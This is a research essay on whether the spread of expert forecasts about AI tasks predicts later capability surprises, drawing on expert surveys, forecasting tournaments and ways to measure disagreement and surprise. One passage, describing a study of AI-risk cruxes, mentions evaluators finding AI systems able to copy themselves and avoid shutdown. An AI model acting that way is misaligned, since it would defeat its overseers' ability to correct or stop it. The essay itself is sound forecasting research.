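# Does expert disagreement about AI tasks predict later surprises in AI capability?

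## The question and the forecasts that can answer it

In 2025 a quarter of the experts on a forecasting panel gave AI a better than 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance below 30% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, November 2025). Ten months later OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled one of these famous mathematical problems, six of which were still open, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

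We cannot tell from one case whether the split was a warning or a coincidence, because the same panel also split on questions that will not be settled for years. For example, its top quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while its bottom quarter expected less than a tenth.

Researchers regularly ask experts when AI will be able to do a particular task, or how likely that is. Experts disagree much more about some tasks than others. If the tasks they disagree about most are also the ones where progress later came as a surprise, then disagreement is an early warning that anyone with survey results already has. A surprise here means an outcome to which the experts' combined forecast gave low probability, or one that came much earlier or later than that forecast said.

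Disagreement is easy to confuse with uncertainty. Disagreement is how far apart experts' forecasts for the same task are, while uncertainty is how wide a range of outcomes a single expert considers plausible. If ten experts all give a task a 50% chance by 2030, they agree completely, though each is as unsure as possible. If five of them instead say 5% and five say 95%, the average is still 50%, but each expert is fairly confident and they disagree sharply.

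### Two hunches that point in opposite directions

Disagreement might predict surprises because both can come from a lack of evidence. When evidence is scarce, experts rely more on their own assumptions, so their forecasts vary more and the outcome is more likely to surprise them. A 2022 forecasting tournament offers some support. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that the tournament's two groups, subject experts and practised generalist forecasters, differed on most questions and differed most on those about AI. Both groups also underestimated AI progress by a wide margin. But they overestimated progress in climate technology, where they disagreed less, and the gap between two groups is a cruder measure of disagreement than the spread among individuals.

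The rival hunch is about blind spots. Experts read the same papers and extend the same trend lines, so they can all be wrong together. Their answers cluster tightly and the outcome lands outside the cluster. The worst surprises would then be the ones that nobody argued about, and a watcher who followed the arguments would be looking the wrong way. The same tournament supplies an example. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to this: 2.3% among the generalists and 8.6% among the subject experts. Both groups thought it very unlikely. (Whether they agreed is less obvious than it looks, since 8.6% is nearly four times 2.3%.)

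The two hunches can both be right, about different tasks. *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (2023) formalizes this distinction in an economic model where forecast errors grow for two separate reasons: the underlying shocks get bigger (agreed uncertainty), or the private information that each forecaster relies on gets noisier and so more dispersed (disagreed uncertainty). If AI forecasting works at all like this, the spread among experts reveals disagreed uncertainty but is a poor guide to agreed uncertainty. Blind spots also create shared error, the part of the forecast error that all experts have in common and that averaging cannot remove.

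A fair test of the hunches needs tasks that brought a surprise and tasks that did not, both among those experts disputed and among those they agreed on. Collecting only famous surprises and looking back at the forecasts leaves out the tasks that brought no surprise, so anecdotes can't decide between the hunches.

### Where the forecasts come from

Many AI forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that can be graded objectively, so that different models get comparable scores. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI progress, describes two that forecasters have used heavily. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, taken from sources such as practice tests for graduate entrance exams. When it appeared in September 2020, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44%. MATH consists of contest problems for strong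 high-school students, without multiple-choice answers, and the best model scored about 7% at its release in January 2021. Benchmarks make forecasts easy to check because the outcome is a number. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which means that the top models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

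Expert surveys reach more people and cover tasks that no benchmark measures. The best-known series began in 2016 with the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which was sent to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and drew 352 replies. It covered 32 milestones, and each went to a random subset of respondents, sometimes as few as 24, which is enough for a rough median but rather few for measuring spread. Later rounds repeated the 32 tasks, so changes in opinion can be tracked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 2022 and 2023 the combined forecast moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Survey respondents have little at stake, however, because any payment they receive typically doesn't depend on how accurate their forecasts are.

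In a forecasting tournament, participants answer questions with precise criteria, and the organisers score their accuracy as outcomes become known. The Olympiad figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (generalist forecasters with top records in earlier tournaments). Participants also tried to persuade one another, which matters when measuring disagreement because argument can bring forecasts closer together without making them more accurate. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes by the time the Forecasting Research Institute assessed them, and only some of those concern AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a looser contest, a survey in which anyone could forecast the year's developments.

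A repeated expert panel surveys the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute started one in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is the panel that split over the Millennium Prize. Murphy and colleagues report that it includes 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. They send out five or six questions roughly every month and plan to continue for at least three years. From the second year they intend to return to old questions, which could eventually show whether the spread of forecasts narrowed or widened as an event approached, whereas a one-off survey records the spread on a single date.

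### How experts give a forecast, and how it is combined and settled

There are two usual ways to ask for a forecast about a task that AI either can or cannot do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, used both. In the fixed-years format, respondents give the probability that AI will reach the milestone within one, five and ten years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they give how many years it will take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. An expert who answers 3, 8 and 25 years sees a 10% chance that AI will do the task within three years, a 50% chance within eight, and a 10% chance that it will take longer than 25. The gap between 3 and 25 shows how uncertain that expert is. Measuring disagreement requires comparing different experts' answers.

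When the outcome is a quantity, such as a benchmark score, the equivalent is a quantile forecast. In LEAP, each expert gives the three numbers that they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below.

Small differences in wording change what people are forecasting. The 2016 survey asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in under a year if it chose to. The 2022 survey asked when it would be "achieved and made public". A task may be feasible for years without any lab doing it, so the dates from the two surveys are not interchangeable.

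Analysts then combine the individual answers into an aggregate forecast, usually by taking the median or the mean. In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts beat the typical individual by roughly one standard deviation of accuracy. Combining forecasts helps because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, but it doesn't correct an error that everybody makes. A median or mean also hides the spread, so analysts often report the interquartile range too, which runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the forecasts. On LEAP, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the interquartile range ran from 9% to 30%. A fuller summary is the pooled distribution, the average of all the experts' probability distributions, which reflects both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Across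 the LEAP questions that allowed the two to be separated, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement and uncertainty each accounted for about half of the total variation.

The last step is resolution, which means deciding how the question turned out using criteria set in advance. Vague criteria leave the outcome open to dispute, and they make people seem to disagree when they have read the question differently. Even careful question writers have this problem. The LEAP team dropped a question about AI in school teaching hours because too many respondents had misunderstood it.

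Once a yes-or-no question resolves, a common measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For an event that happens, a forecast of 81% scores about 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

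### What an answer would change

Governments, AI companies and outside evaluators cannot test for every capability, so they have to choose which ones to test for and how often. Broad trends are of limited help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that particular abilities can appear abruptly while overall performance improves steadily. For instance, models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. The report adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to fix in advance which observable events would make them revise their plans, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own, but someone still has to choose those events.

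If the thin-knowledge hunch is right, the tasks that experts dispute most in existing surveys should be tested first. If the blind-spot hunch is right, testing those tasks first would do harm, because it would draw attention to the disputes while a consensus that some other ability is decades off wrongly reassured people. If neither is right, disagreement should carry no weight in deciding what to monitor.

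### Nobody appears to have tested the link on AI tasks

Searches under six wordings found no published study that ranks a large set of AI tasks by expert disagreement and then checks which of them brought surprises, though an obscure one may exist. A few studies score AI forecasts but sort the results by other factors. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned 111 AI questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. Its analysis breaks accuracy down by subject, crowd size and how far ahead the forecasts were made. Levermore (2023) found that the median forecasts from the 2016 survey had a Brier score of 0.21, and that the experts would have done worse had they all been either more bullish or more bearish. The Forecasting Research Institute compared groups of participants and methods of aggregation.

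The same omission appears in an earlier research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), which shares its main title with the 2022 survey. A dozen experts rated possible research questions from 1 to 5, and how best to validate forecasts scored highest for importance, at 4.62. None of the questions was about whether disagreement is informative. One practical reason for the omission is the lack of resolved forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses.

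Researchers mostly use expert disagreement for purposes other than predicting surprises. Sarma and colleagues write, "Structured disagreement matters more than consensus," but they want to use it to diagnose whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. They do not say that it predicts surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats a wide split as an opportunity to find out later who was right and then see what those people believe about other things. Economists come closest to treating disagreement as a predictor of surprise. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025), which deals with professional forecasts for the European Central Bank, uses the standard deviation across forecasters as an indicator of forecast quality and hypothesises that accuracy falls when it is high.

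The closest thing to a direct test uses AI forecasts of prices. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) sorted 928 forecasts from a council of AI models into four equal groups by how much the models disagreed. The average error doubled, from 10.31 percentage points in the group with the least disagreement to 21.05 in the group with the most. But the error of a no-skill baseline, which always predicts that the price will stay where it is, also doubled, from 9.89 to 21.15. After subtracting the baseline's error, the difference between the two groups was −0.52 points, with a 95% interval from −1.74 to 0.69. That is indistinguishable from zero, so the doubling doesn't support the thin-knowledge hunch.

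So disagreement did pick out the prices that later moved a long way, which may be enough for someone who wants early warning of large moves. But volatility also doubled across the same four groups, so a plain volatility measure might have given the same warning without any forecasts. The same could easily happen with AI tasks, because a benchmark on which scores have just started to climb is likely both to divide experts and to end up far from where it began. A test on AI tasks therefore has to check whether expert disagreement improves predictions based on the pace of progress already visible. That will require new calculations on data that other people published for other purposes.

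## Measuring how much experts disagree, and how much of it is noise

Testing whether expert disagreement predicts surprises in AI capability requires a measure of how much experts disagree about each task. The raw spread of their answers isn't enough, because some of it may come from each expert's own uncertainty, confusing questions, or careless answers.

### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

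Suppose three experts forecast the best score on a benchmark in 2030. Anna expects 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ben also expects 40%, but he is less sure, so his standard deviation is 20 points. Carla expects 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. We average their three probability distributions into a pooled distribution. The law of total variance then splits its variance (the square of the standard deviation) into two parts:

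total variance = mean of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The individual variances are 100, 400 and 100, and their mean, 200, is the uncertainty. The individual means are 40, 40 and 70, which average 50. They lie 10, 10 and 20 points from that average, and the mean of the squared distances, (100 + 100 + 400) / 3 = 200, is the disagreement. The total is 400, half of which is disagreement.

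If all three experts became twice as unsure without changing their means, uncertainty would rise to 800 and disagreement would stay at 200. Disagreement's share of the total would fall from 50% to 20%, even though the experts would be as far apart as before. Someone looking for an early warning therefore needs the amount of disagreement rather than its share.

Murphy and colleagues applied the same formula to the first three surveys of the LEAP panel. Across all the questions on which experts could give a range, disagreement made up 51% of the variance and uncertainty 49%. The calculation needs a full probability distribution from each expert, but the experts had given only their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so the team fitted a curve to those three numbers. They used a beta distribution for outcomes with both a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for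 outcomes with only one limit. They then averaged the curves, giving more weight to the kinds of expert under-represented in the sample.

No expert gave a number for any percentile below the 25th or above the 75th, so the tails of these curves are partly guesswork. Because variance depends heavily on the tails, "about half each" is probably as precise as the result gets. Murphy and colleagues also caution that a pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast. Even if every forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, the average of their distributions generally isn't well calibrated.

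On the panel's question about work hours assisted by generative AI, the amount of disagreement grew much more than its share of the variance. The share rose from 35% in the forecasts for 2025 to 47% in those for 2030, while the standard deviation of the pooled distribution grew from 5.7 to 22 percentage points. Together, these figures imply a standard deviation for disagreement alone of about 3.4 points for 2025 and about 15 points for 2030, more than four times as much.

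### Choosing a measure of spread

The standard deviation is an acceptable measure of disagreement about benchmark scores but a poor one for dates. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw answers from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. One question asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Some respondents had answered "never", which the survey team recorded as 100 million years, and a few such answers are enough to dominate both the mean and the standard deviation.

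The interquartile range avoids this problem because it ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the answers. For the same reason, it might hardly change if a fifth of the experts came to believe that a breakthrough was two years away, and those experts could be the ones most worth listening to.

A ratio is often a better measure of disagreement about dates than a difference, because differences nearly always make distant milestones look more disputed than near ones. On the same question, the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers were 20 and 200 years for the date of a 50% chance, and 10 and 100 years for the date of a 10% chance. The difference is twice as large for the 50% date (180 years against 90), but the ratio is ten for both. The ratio has to use years from the survey date, not calendar years.

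Some researchers compare the medians of two groups, such as subject experts and superforecasters. This is convenient when individual answers are unavailable, but it misses disagreement inside the groups. Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar forecasts on average, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Anyone who looked only at those averages would have concluded that the panel largely agreed.

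None of these measures can distinguish two opposed camps from an even spread of opinion, but a histogram can. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents' answers implied for the full automation of labour by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. Answers about machines doing every task showed no such strong split at any date. There are also formal tests, such as the dip test, which measures how far a set of answers departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. Its results need careful interpretation because people like round numbers, so a pile of answers at 10% and another at 50% may reflect this habit rather than two camps.

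Published confidence intervals do not measure disagreement. The interval around the combined forecast was narrower in the 2023 survey than in 2022, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains that this was because many more people answered, not because their forecasts had converged.

### Why "very unlikely" hides disagreement

For yes-or-no questions, the measured disagreement has a ceiling that depends on the average answer. Let p be the mean of the experts' probabilities. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the mean of the squared probabilities is at most p. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so:

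variance ≤ p − p² = p(1 − p)

The mean of a set of probability forecasts limits how large their standard deviation can be. When the mean is 50%, the standard deviation can be as high as 50 percentage points, but when the mean is 2%, it cannot exceed 14 points. Forecasts reach these limits only if every expert answers either 0% or 100%. With a mean of 2%, that requires one expert in fifty to be certain that the event will happen and the other forty-nine to be certain that it won't.

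The variance of experts' probability forecasts cannot exceed p(1 − p), where p is their average, so it must be small when p is near 0 or 1. This can bias a test of early warning in either direction. An early surprise on a yes-or-no question is an event with a low aggregate forecast, so the variance beforehand was bound to be small. A researcher who ranked tasks by variance could therefore find that experts agree before surprises, whatever the experts knew. Measuring surprise by the average Brier score would create the opposite bias. The expected Brier score of a well-calibrated forecast is also p(1 − p), so long shots would show both low disagreement and low average error, and disagreement would seem to predict error.

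One remedy is to divide the variance by its ceiling. The result runs from 0 to 1, and it is the same disagreement share that the law of total variance gives, because p(1 − p) is the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome. Another is to convert each probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is now one expert's forecast, and measure the spread on that scale. Log-odds stretch out the differences near 0% and 100%. The two remedies can give quite different impressions:

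| Two forecasts | Gap in percentage points | Variance as a share of its ceiling | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% and 8.6% | 6.3 | 2% | 1.4 |
| 50% and 80% | 30 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 5% and 95% | 90 | 81% | 5.9 |

The first row shows the probabilities that superforecasters and subject experts gave in 2022 for AI reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The two groups nearly agreed in percentage points, but their odds differed by a factor of four, which is the same distance in log-odds as between 50% and 80%. Whether this surprise followed agreement or disagreement therefore depends partly on the scale used.

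Log-odds are only meaningful if people who write 0.1% mean something different from people who write 1%. They also become infinite at 0% and 100%. Adamczewski ran into this when trying to average forecasts on an odds scale, because at nearly every date many respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Replacing those values with 1% or 0.1% would avoid the infinities, but the choice is arbitrary and changes the result a great deal. The safest test is probably to compare tasks with similar mean forecasts and check that the answer is the same on the probability and log-odds scales.

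### Where the disagreement comes from

People can give different answers for at least four reasons, and only two of them have much to do with what anyone knows about AI. Scarce evidence, the cause proposed by the thin-knowledge hunch, may therefore not explain all disagreement.

First, experts disagree partly because they have different information. Staff at AI companies see results before the public does. Several members of the LEAP panel skip questions on which they have inside information, so the spread of its answers may leave out the people who know most.

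Experts can also share the same facts but hold different theories of progress. Two LEAP panellists cited nearly the same period to explain their forecasts. One saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. The other called progress over the last three years "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow. They disagree about how to extrapolate from those years, so more data about them would not settle the argument.

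Forecasts can also differ because experts read the question differently. One LEAP question described a "slow progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that this scenario was "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). One of the panel's researchers replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. People who disagree that much about what a description means, or about what AI can do today, will give different forecasts even if they expect the same future.

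Finally, some answers are careless. The 2023 survey asked for three pairs of dates and probabilities per milestone. In 555 of 17,793 answers (about 3%), the probability that AI would have reached the milestone fell at later dates, which is impossible. The team removed these and another 568 that were incomplete. LEAP's experts spend more time, a median of 44 minutes per survey against an estimated 16 for the 2023 survey, and they also give written reasons. The LEAP team excluded only two experts for low effort, defined as averaging under 15 minutes per survey and under ten words per explanation. Still, a few panellists forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be lower than the existing record, and the team raised those forecasts to match it.

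Obvious carelessness is therefore rare among experts, at least after cleaning. But cleaning only catches impossible answers, so someone who types 10, 20 and 50 years for every task without thinking will pass.

### How far the question itself can move the answer

Misreadings and careless answers are hard to count directly. The effect of wording is easier to measure because the survey team gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question, so any large difference between the groups must come from the wording.

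The 2023 survey asked half of the respondents about human-level AI in the fixed-years format and the other half in the fixed-probabilities format. The fixed-years group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers in 34 years, compared with 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

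How the question is asked can also have a large effect on forecasts for a single occupation. Adamczewski looked at the forecast that AI has a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. This was the median answer among respondents who had to assign probabilities to fixed years. Among those who had to name the year, about 85% gave an earlier date, so the same forecast would count as unusually sceptical in that group.

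Changing "tasks" to "occupations" made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three rounds of the survey. An occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks, so all occupations should become automatable at about the same time as all tasks, or earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls the result surprising and offers no firm explanation. The questions also differed in other ways. Respondents forecast several particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before forecasting all occupations, and only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. So the 69-year gap may not be purely an effect of wording, and some people think the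 two milestones are different things.

The most extreme case comes from a survey that asked college graduates how likely human extinction is by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the survey asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when it asked for odds of one in some number and showed examples of rare events such as lightning strikes. The LEAP researcher who replied to Bouchard pointed out that this is largely a problem with measuring tiny probabilities, so ordinary questions about AI tasks should not show effects this large.

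When everyone answers the same version of a question, its wording tends to shift their answers in the same direction. This bias becomes part of the error they share, but the spread of their answers may barely change. Wording adds to measured disagreement mainly when analysts combine answers to two versions or when people interpret one version in different ways.

We can roughly estimate how much the choice of question format adds to the disagreement. Among the respondents who named years for human-level performance on all tasks, the 15th and 85th percentiles for the 50% date were 7 and 50 years, a factor of about seven. Answers in the two formats differ by a factor of two. If the answers in each format follow a bell curve of the same width on a logarithmic scale, the choice of format would account for about 12% of the variance in the combined answers. This effect is worth removing, but most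 of the disagreement would remain.

### A question about votes that became a probability

The second problem, that people can read one version of a question in two ways, affected a headline result of the LEAP panel. The first release of the report, in November 2025, gave 23% as the average expert's estimate of the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid", at the end of 2030, as the best description of what had happened, not how likely rapid progress was.

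Bouchard compared this to an election. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not give the candidate a 55% chance of winning, which might be 70% or 90%. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. Adapting one of those examples, suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of panellists to recognise it, and if it doesn't, expects 20% of them to say "rapid" anyway. The share of votes to expect is then:

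0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

This expert should answer 36%, although their probability of rapid progress is 23%. That answer is best only because LEAP scores such questions by squared error, which rewards forecasting the average outcome. If LEAP scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%.

Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation. The question came with more than three pages of scenario descriptions, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Some of the panel probably answered the question about votes, while others gave their own probability of rapid progress. The middle half of the answers spanned 20 points, from 10% to 30%. As in the example, two experts with identical beliefs could differ by 13 points just because they understood the question differently.

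The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and corrected the wording. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change in its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*. It also defended the design, on the grounds that it can score a question about future votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was really rapid. titotal suggested asking both questions, which would have kept the scoring and shown what the experts believed. The mistake affected one of 18 questions, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report. However, this question is best left out of a study of disagreement.

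### What experts believe about their own disagreement

Asking experts how contested a forecast is would save a lot of work. The 2023 survey came close to this, with 671 respondents rating how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% said "not much".

Their forecasts were further apart than that suggests. Among respondents who gave a probability for human-level performance on all tasks within 20 years, the median was 30%, but 15% of them said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more. So nearly a third held a view far from the median, three times as many as thought they disagreed a lot. (The comparison is rough, because "a lot" has no agreed size and most people really are fairly close to the median.)

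The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, for their own views and for predictions of their colleagues' views. They considerably overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve the field's practical problems. On another question, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. A researcher on either side could easily have assumed that most of the field agreed with them. Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in the target population took part, so some of the mismatch may come from who chose to answer. Still, the survey gives little reason to trust experts' impressions of where their field disagrees.

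### A dispute that near-term evidence barely touches

Disagreement that comes from different information or from misreadings should shrink when people compare notes. An adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, is an unusually thorough way to do this. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. At the start, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The median estimate was 25% in the worried group and 0.10% among the sceptics.

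Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. By the end, the median forecast was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among worried participants, and many of those who had changed their forecasts said they did so for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding and lack of effort therefore explain little of this gap.

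The participants also looked for cruxes, events that would change their minds and whose outcome would be known by 2030. For each candidate, they estimated its probability and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened and if it didn't. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

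Despite these differences, both sides thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks. They disagreed about what would follow, and when. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their disagreement reflected their general outlooks. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct.

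These 22 people took part because they disagreed so strongly, so they can't show how typical experts differ over a particular task. But the study suggests that a strong, persistent dispute about AI in general may do little to identify the next surprising capability. If one expert is more bullish than another about everything, their difference will appear on every task. Disagreement can only work as an early warning if it is higher on some tasks than on others.

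### Checks that separate opinion from noise

The first check is whether the same tasks are the most disputed in both question formats when the spread is measured separately for each. Tasks that look disputed in only one format may just have been confusing to answer in that format.

The experts' written reasons can show whether they interpreted the question the same way. The LEAP team collects these reasons for every forecast. The older surveys mostly collected numbers, so they can no longer be checked this way.

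Asking the same people again after a few weeks would show how much of the spread in their forecasts is random. If Anna says 2030 and Ben says 2045, and a month later they swap answers, they never disagreed much. LEAP will repeat questions only about once a year, and in a year of fast progress people may change their answers for good reasons.

An analyst can remove the effect of each expert's general outlook by calculating how much earlier or later their forecasts are than the average across many tasks, then subtracting that difference from each of their answers. The remaining disagreement is specific to each task. This works best when everyone answers the same questions. In the 2023 survey, each person saw only four of the 39 tasks, so the correction would be crude.

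The last check, which needs no new data, is to split the respondents at random into two halves, measure disagreement on every task in each half, and compare the rankings. With few respondents, the rankings may not match. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, perhaps after taking logarithms, a standard deviation based on 24 people, as in the smallest groups in the 2016 survey, is typically off by about 15%. With 250 people, roughly the number who forecast each task in 2023, it is typically off by 4% or 5%. These errors also weaken any correlation between disagreement and later surprises, so a small survey may show no link even if one exists.

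## Deciding when progress counts as a surprise

Testing the link also means ranking tasks by how surprising their outcomes were, and there is no standard way to do that. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 mathematical definitions from research on the brain and behaviour. Some measure the gap between a prediction and an observation, while others measure how much the observer's beliefs change afterwards. The choice matters because several natural measures depend on the spread of the forecasts, so they would correlate with disagreement even if disagreement were useless for predicting surprises.

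### The candidate measures

For a yes-or-no question, the obvious measure is the probability p that the aggregate forecast gave to what actually happened. Its logarithm gives the surprisal, in bits:

surprisal = −log₂(p)

An outcome with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The superforecasters' 2.3% probability for Olympiad gold gives 5.4 bits. Surprisal rises as probability falls, so ranking tasks from most to least surprising gives the same order with either measure. The logarithm matters only when the results are averaged, because it gives extra weight to very unlikely outcomes that happened.

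A date or a score has a place in the forecast distribution, which is the probability that the forecast gave to anything earlier or lower. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median answers for writing good Python code were a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. Suppose the ability arrived after five years. If we draw a straight line between the first two points, its place is:

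10% + 40% × (5 − 3) / (10 − 3) ≈ 21%

That is early, but not very surprising. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, about three of the survey's 32 milestones should arrive in the earliest tenth of their forecast distributions.

Another option for dates is the log ratio of the two waiting times, both counted from the day of the forecast:

log ratio = log₂(forecast waiting time / actual waiting time)

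If the median forecast is 10 years and AI can do the task after five, the log ratio is +1, because the task took half the expected time. If it takes 20 years, the log ratio is −1. Measured in years, the second error would be twice as large as the first. Epidemiologists have the same problem with fast-growing case numbers, and *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) uses logarithms partly to stop extreme forecasts from dominating the results.

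AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a similar ratio without the logarithm. It grades AI 2027, a detailed scenario the group published in April 2025, and finds that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, or −0.6 on the logarithmic scale. That figure averages over categories of prediction. A simple average of all 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power, gives 75%.

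The raw miss, which is the actual score minus the forecast, is easier to understand. Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, to reach 88% by the end of the year. It reached 81%, a miss of −7 points. But the same miss can look small or large depending on what it is compared with. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, which fell short by 10.5 points, or about an eighth of the predicted score but four-fifths of the predicted improvement.

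A jump off the earlier trend can be measured without any expert forecasts. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) expresses it in years of progress at the earlier rate:

jump = (new value − old value) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts measures a jump in technological progress by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. If a record stood at 600 units, had been growing by two units a year, and reached 800 five years later, the gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate from 10 years and large from 100. It found 88 jumps of at least 10 years in 38 technological trends chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, but judged only 20 of the 88 to be clear departures from the trend.

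The size of a jump depends heavily on how the analyst extends the earlier trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows 11 jumps of more than ten years between 1637 and 1876 if the trend is treated as linear or exponential, but none if it is treated as hyperbolic. A jump also differs from a surprise, because experts may foresee a jump or fail to foresee steady progress. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was not a ten-year jump when measured against the two previous years of competition results. A benchmark that saturates within two years of release provides little trend against which to measure a jump.

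The last candidate is how far experts later revise their forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, add up the squared changes in a probability over time:

movement = Σ (new probability − previous probability)²

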